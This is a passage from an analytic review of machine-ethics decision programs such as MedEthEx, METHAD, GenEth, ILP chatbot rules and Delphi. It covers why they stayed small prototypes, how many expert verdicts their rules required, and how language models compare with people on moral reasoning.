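The example is weaker evidence that the model can judge which facts are relevant, because the opinion includes the Board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts, so the Board had already decided which facts mattered. One of the extracted causal chains leads from a lack of competence to the violation of an obligation, which is already a moral verdict. An engineer's own account of a new dilemma would be a harder test, but Rauch and Weber leave an interface for user-written descriptions to future work.

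The retrieval results are indirect evidence that the extraction is useful. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* reports that, across 119 cases, ProEthica's methods recovered the precedents the Board had cited at three to eight times the random rate. Most suggestions could still have been wrong. If the Board cited three of the other 118 cases, for example, a random suggestion would be correct 2.5 percent of the time, and eight times that is about 20 percent. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) also reports that people trained in engineering judged five types of analysis based on the extracted items and found each type helpful.

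*Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) compares models with people more directly. It uses 196 cases in research ethics, each with an expert's opinion, and includes answers from four non-experts. The non-experts' answers sometimes came close to the models' in semantic similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are in meaning. But this is a loose standard for encoding. Two opinions about the facial surgery could discuss the same depression and benefits in similar terms, yet disagree about whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which would reverse the advice in MedEthEx.

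In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to label 500 items based on ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, and to indicate the grounds for each label. The models often chose the same label as the majority of people. But they relied on harm, respect, promise-keeping, justice and other grounds to different degrees than people did, even when the labels matched.

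This difference matters especially for a duty-based program, which receives the grounds as input and works out the verdict itself. Suppose a model counts the growth on the surgery patient's face as some harm as well as a large lost benefit. MedEthEx will still advise the doctor to try again, so a test that compares only verdicts will not reveal the error. But the same mistake about the virus patient's symptoms would reverse the advice for him. People are not always right, though, when they and models cite different grounds.

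*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the considerations that people and models list for the same dilemmas. Consequences, harm and benefit made up a larger share of the considerations that only people listed than of those that only models listed. The reverse was true of practical wisdom and the framing of the problem. Both differences held for every model. These shares cover only the considerations that did not match, so they do not show that models usually overlook harm. For one of the checks, the researchers used only the 100 of 500 dilemmas where people's unmatched considerations were most concentrated. Still, harm and benefit are two of the three features MedEthEx needs, so anyone who used a model to score its cases should check whether the model had missed them.

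Tailoring is also possible with a language model. Someone has to write the instructions that define what counts as harm, and that person can keep adjusting them until the program gives the expected verdicts.

A more direct test would be to give clinicians and a model written descriptions of the same patients and compare their scores for each duty. The test could then be repeated with the descriptions reworded. "He has accepted life as an outcast" and "he has given up hope of a normal life" could describe the same man, but the second sounds more like depression. The wording could change the autonomy score that a person or a model gives him, which could in turn change whether the doctor tries to persuade him.

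## Why the systems stayed small

MedEthEx's rule covered only one type of dilemma. The team would have needed new verdicts from ethicists for every other type, so faster encoding alone would not have made the system a general adviser on medical ethics.

### How many verdicts a rule needs

When each action scores from −2 to 2 on a duty, the difference between two actions' scores can take nine values, from −4 to 4. Three duties therefore give 9<sup>3</sup> = 729 combinations, and the seven duties on Ross's list give 9<sup>7</sup> = 4,782,969, too many for any ethicist to judge one at a time.

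A general rule reduces the number of combinations an ethicist has to judge. One of the 729 combinations is a tie, and half of the rest repeat the other half with the two actions swapped, which leaves 364 questions. In 124 of these, one action is at least as good as the other on every duty, so they don't require an ethicist. The other 240 are real conflicts between duties. With seven duties, the same steps leave 2,313,360 conflicts, because one action is rarely at least as good as the other on all seven.

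Each verdict also settles every conflict in which every duty favors the preferred action at least as much as in the original case. The table shows the number of such conflicts for two of MedEthEx's training cases, assuming that the two actions are equal on the four extra duties.

| Verdict | Conflicts settled with three duties | Conflicts settled with seven duties |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the religious patient's refusal | 112 of 240 (47%) | 70,000 of 2,313,360 (3%) |
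| Try again with the cancer patient | 18 of 240 (7.5%) | 11,250 of 2,313,360 (0.5%) |

The religious patient's case settles so many conflicts because the doctor should accept his refusal even though it risks the greatest possible harm and loss of benefit. An ethicist with little time should therefore start with cases like his, where the overridden duties are as strong as they can be.

The Andersons' programs needed even fewer verdicts because they made each clause as loose as possible, but their answers for combinations of duties that nobody had judged were guesses. GenEth's driving rule contradicted itself on many of these combinations.

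The problem is also smaller for a single dilemma than the count of nearly five million suggests, because only 18 of the 364 questions can arise when a patient refuses treatment. The number of combinations helps explain why nobody learned one rule for all of Ross's duties, but not why the teams didn't add more dilemmas, each with its own short rule.

Meier and colleagues later tried to cover many dilemmas at once with METHAD, a clinical-ethics program. It takes 20 inputs, including the likely gain in life expectancy, the patient's capacity to decide and how well an advance directive fits the situation. To update each concept in its network, the program multiplies the values of the linked concepts by the weights of the links, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the values settle. The final output runs from 0 (strongly against a medical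 intervention) to 1 (strongly in favor).

Meier and colleagues found the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose answers come closest to the expected ones, combines them and makes a few random changes. Even if each input had only two values, there would be more than a million combinations of inputs. The team had 69 cases, mostly from textbooks, and added copies in which they changed one input at a time.

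Meier and colleagues trained the program on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits. It agreed with the expected answer in 92 percent of the training cases and 75 percent of the test cases. Test agreement was between 75 and 92 percent for the four categories with at least 11 cases, but only 68, 60 and 27 percent for the three categories with fewer than ten. This supports the idea that a shortage of judged cases limits such programs. However, the categories may also differ in difficulty, and the 27 percent figure comes from only three cases about mental health. The researchers estimate that the program would need hundreds more cases.

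METHAD's most serious early mistake was on the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, METHAD rated treating them against their will 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Many training cases paired treatment with a likely gain in life and few side effects, and the network had not learned that autonomy can override such a gain. The Andersons had a similar difficulty when they tried to weight and add their scores.

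Meier and colleagues added more cases in which autonomy decides the answer, and in the published results agreement is highest for refusals. But they could correct the mistake only because they already knew the right answer. A similar mistake in a combination that no ethicist has considered would look like ordinary advice.

### One dilemma at a time

EthEl reused MedEthEx's principle, but the dilemma was closely related and involved the same three duties, and even there the principle had gaps. GenEth learned a separate principle for each of its domains, and the later care robot needed a new one with seven duties. No other team seems to have used any of these principles in its own system.

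A principle is hard to apply to a new kind of dilemma because its minimum differentials depend on what the scores mean. In MedEthEx, an autonomy differential of 3 means that the patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous. An ethicist could also score autonomy in a case where a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient's wife about his infection. But a differential of 3 would then have nothing to do with refusing treatment, so the clause that protects the religious patient would have no clear meaning.

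The Andersons' method was easier to reuse than their rules. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which the Andersons, Edmond Awad and Beishui Liao applied it to public opinion. The researchers asked people about short dilemmas, such as whether an autonomous vehicle should spare its passengers or pedestrians, and used ILP to turn the answers into rules for machines and policies for people to read. This approach does not need ethicists, but the resulting rules only summarize public opinion.

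Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, applied ILP to customer-service chatbots. Companies' codes of conduct contain broad principles such as honesty, and the program was meant to learn the more detailed rules that these codes leave out. A trainer enters a customer's question and a reply, along with facts about the reply and a verdict on whether it is unethical. The published example begins as follows:

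1. A reply recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. The trainer calls it unethical, and the program starts with the rule that every reply is unethical.
2. The trainer accepts a reply that has evidence behind it. The program narrows the rule to replies without supporting evidence.
3. A reply warns customers that they will become fat without the product. It exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer calls it unethical.
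4. The trainer accepts a reply that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. The program adds a second rule, that replies which spread false beliefs are unethical.

The program judges one reply at a time, so it does not need a pair of actions. But it has no duties or levels, and it cannot tell which of two unethical replies is less bad. The fourth example causes another problem. Dyoub and colleagues say manipulating customers through fear or sadness is unethical, yet a frightening sales pitch would pass both rules if it were true and supported by evidence. The feature "exploits emotions" does not distinguish manipulation from an acceptable appeal to feelings.

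The team ran a preliminary experiment with a small set of examples and planned to test the program in real chats. A year later, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argued in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that ILP suits ethics because it needs few examples and produces readable rules. They still presented the chatbot as a case study and reported no test with customers. Learning from few examples made it easier to start in a new domain, but the program remained a prototype.

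METHAD handled a wider range of cases than any of the Andersons' rules. Its cases included abortion, consent by minors, advance directives, futile treatment and the withdrawal of treatment. This range was possible partly because the decision in every case was whether to carry out a medical intervention. As Meier and colleagues acknowledge, this excludes many other questions that hospitals bring to ethicists, such as whether a doctor may break a confidence.

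### The missing duty of justice

The plan to add justice to MedEthEx does not seem to have led to a published program. EthEl kept the original three duties, and the care robot's seven duties do not include justice.

METHAD left justice out too. Meier and colleagues explain that theories of justice disagree about how to distribute health care fairly. A utilitarian would put resources where they do the most good, an egalitarian would stress equal access, and a libertarian would prioritize individual choice.

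Health systems also follow different theories of justice. Britain's National Health Service relies heavily on quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines the length and quality of life, while the United States has traditionally left more to individuals. Countries' guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic also differed widely. Scoring justice would have built one country's policy into METHAD, so the program leaves questions such as cost to its user.

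Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, suggest that this omission may bias METHAD towards intervention. That is plausible, because high costs or a shortage of beds usually count against treating a particular patient. They also object that the program has no neutral result. In the tests, an output of exactly 0.5 counted as approval, although it should mean the reasons are evenly balanced.

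The program could easily report a tie, but justice is a much harder problem. A hospital could choose its own theory of justice and train a local version, but the program would then be applying the hospital's policy. It could not help anyone decide whether that policy was fair.

### Where ethicists agree

The Andersons' method learns only from cases on which ethicists agree, and the Andersons think machines should not act in other cases. Meier and colleagues point out that a competent patient's right to refuse treatment is part of the law, and that many other clinical dilemmas have more controversial solutions. A doctor facing the religious patient could therefore ask the hospital's lawyer what to do. She is more likely to want help with a case like that of the pregnant Jehovah's Witness, but the Andersons' method could learn nothing from the hospital committee that considered it, because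 the committee could not agree after two years.

The restriction is easier to defend for a machine that acts than for one that gives advice. A reminder robot can leave controversial decisions to its overseer and still do most of its work. An adviser that doesn't answer controversial questions is much less useful, although it could still help a new doctor who does not know what ethicists agree on.

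An adviser could also describe the disagreement. It might report that three of five ethicists would respect a patient's refusal and that the other two doubt he understands his illness. GenEth could not do this, because it treated opposite verdicts on the same scores as a mistake to remove.

Meier and colleagues took their cases from published collections. Where a collection did not suggest an answer, the team's ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. The team also considered learning from court judgments but rejected them because the law and ethics can differ. They rejected public surveys as too simple for clinical cases.

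This lets METHAD handle controversial cases, but it makes the program a predictor of committees' decisions, much as MoralDM predicted ordinary people's choices. Meier and colleagues accept that the committees' decisions are not morally objective. METHAD's output, a number between 0 and 1, can flag a borderline case. But an output of 0.6 does not mean that 60 percent of ethicists would approve, because the team did not collect several ethicists' judgments on each case.

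*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* argues that ethical expectations vary too much between places for one robot to suit them all, and that writing new rules for each place would be expensive. It cites an estimate that an autonomous vehicle would need nearly 200 rules. The paper's medication robot instead has locally adjustable settings for how much weight it gives to the resident's well-being and autonomy and how much risk it will accept.

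Normally, the robot obeys the resident, and if he acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medication, it tells a care worker. It may bend a rule only if its settings allow this and similar stored cases support it. Only one care practitioner, with more than ten years of experience, judged those cases, so they could not show whether other experts would disagree.

Local settings make sense where reasonable people differ, for example about how many reminders are too many. They are more worrying when the people who choose the settings have their own interests. A care home afraid of lawsuits could set the value of its residents' autonomy very low.

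Other researchers have independently arrived at restrictions similar to the Andersons'. Coin and Dubljević use a model that judges a situation by the agent, the deed and the consequences. At first, they would let machines decide only when all three are good or all three are bad. This leaves out cases like their own example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building. The robot finds one person with a trapped leg and another who is unconscious, and has to choose between bringing them out and searching for more survivors. Searching could save more lives, but the building may collapse further onto the two people already found.

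Even some of the much larger projects that followed avoided disputed cases. According to Zhong and colleagues, the ETHICS dataset, which researchers use to train and test language models, includes only scenarios with a clear and unambiguous answer. It has far more examples than the Andersons had, so a shortage of cases cannot be the only reason for avoiding controversy. Researchers also need a way to tell whether a program's answer is right, which is difficult when experts disagree.

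### Small teams and few users

Small teams are a plausible reason for the lack of field trials. None of the six original programs had more than four main authors. A team of that size can write a program and test it on a few dozen cases, but a hospital trial also needs clinicians, patients, approval and people to maintain the software.

METHAD suggests that better connections are not enough for a system to grow. Its authors included medical ethicists at the Technical University of Munich, which has its own hospital and ethics committee, and the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) paid for the work. Still, the systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* lists METHAD's status as "proof of concept". IEAI's *METHAD* (2024) lists a website and several publications as the project's outputs.

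Clinicians may also have had little demand for such a program. PhilArchive lists a 2022 reply to Meier and colleagues by Aurelia Sauerbrei, Nina Hallowell and Angeliki Kerasidou, whose title calls the program "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem". Meier and colleagues suggest uses such as training medical students, giving families informal guidance when a case is too minor for a committee, and handling emergencies that require more decisions than people can make in time. These uses are reasonable, but neither MedEthEx nor METHAD seems to have had the regular users that a program needs.

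In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a recent pilot study that asked potential users what they wanted from a care robot. Eleven older adults and nine family care partners met Sava, a humanoid robot designed for conversation and emotional support. They were most interested in whether they would get along with the robot and in the quality of its company. Many worried that it would talk down to older people.

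The Andersons' duties did not cover this concern. Respess and colleagues argue that robots like Sava need explicit ethical guidance, for instance when deciding whether to let a stranger into the house, but they do not report testing such guidance.

| Later system | What it handled | How its builders tested it | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyoub and colleagues' chatbot rules | Whether a customer-service reply is unethical | A preliminary experiment with a few examples | None |
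| METHAD | Whether to carry out a medical intervention | Repeated splits of 69 cases | None in a clinic |
| *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* | What to do when a resident has not taken medication | A simulation, with comments from ethicists | None |
| Sava | Conversation and emotional support | A pilot with 20 people | The pilot only |

Only one of these systems reached its intended users, and it did so without an ethical decision program. The selection is small, but it fits with the earlier programs, whose builders tested the programs' answers and not their usefulness to a patient or clinician.

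### Isolated projects and the turn to machine learning

Many machine ethics projects were tested even less. Zhong and colleagues found no evaluation in nearly half of the papers they examined on top-down approaches, which start from an ethical theory or a set of rules. They suggest this may be mainly because researchers had not finished their programs. Most papers on systems that learn from examples did include an evaluation. The figure for top-down approaches does not include Truth-Teller, SIROCCO or MedEthEx, because Zhong and colleagues count the first two as example-based and MedEthEx as a hybrid.

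The field also lacks a standard test. Researchers usually choose their own dilemmas and criteria, so a new team cannot easily show that its program is better than an older one. This makes it harder to build on earlier work. Zhong and colleagues observe that researchers have clustered around particular techniques and rarely collaborate with those who use other techniques.

The papers show signs of this isolation. Meier and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one team that had tried to build an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics, and cited MedEthEx. They seem to have missed a 2014 program by Meisam Azad-Manjiri, which learned a decision tree from biomedical ethicists' judgments and used the same principles. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties, although the Andersons had rejected weights and used minimums instead.

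Zhong and colleagues call case-based reasoning outdated in machine ethics and attribute this to the rise of machine learning, which appears to be more scalable and efficient. That rise may explain why few people continued the work on Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. It is a weaker explanation for why SIROCCO itself stopped growing, because McLaren published his main article on it in 2003, about a decade before neural networks came to dominate AI research.

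Some researchers still used the older methods. The designers of the tunable medication robot chose case-based reasoning because people can trace a decision to the stored cases behind it. Meier and colleagues avoided large neural networks because these need far more examples and are difficult to inspect.

Delphi, a neural network that Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, could answer moral questions in ordinary language about a wide range of everyday situations. They trained it on a large collection of people's moral judgments, so nobody had to define duties or score actions for it. Its answers matched people's judgments with high accuracy.

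Delphi overcame the narrowness of the earlier programs but soon drew other objections. According to Zhong and colleagues, critics argued that data about what people think cannot establish what is right, and that automating moral decisions discourages debate. Members of the public found inconsistent and offensive answers and could change a verdict by rewording the question, whereas MedEthEx gave the same advice whenever a doctor entered the same scores.
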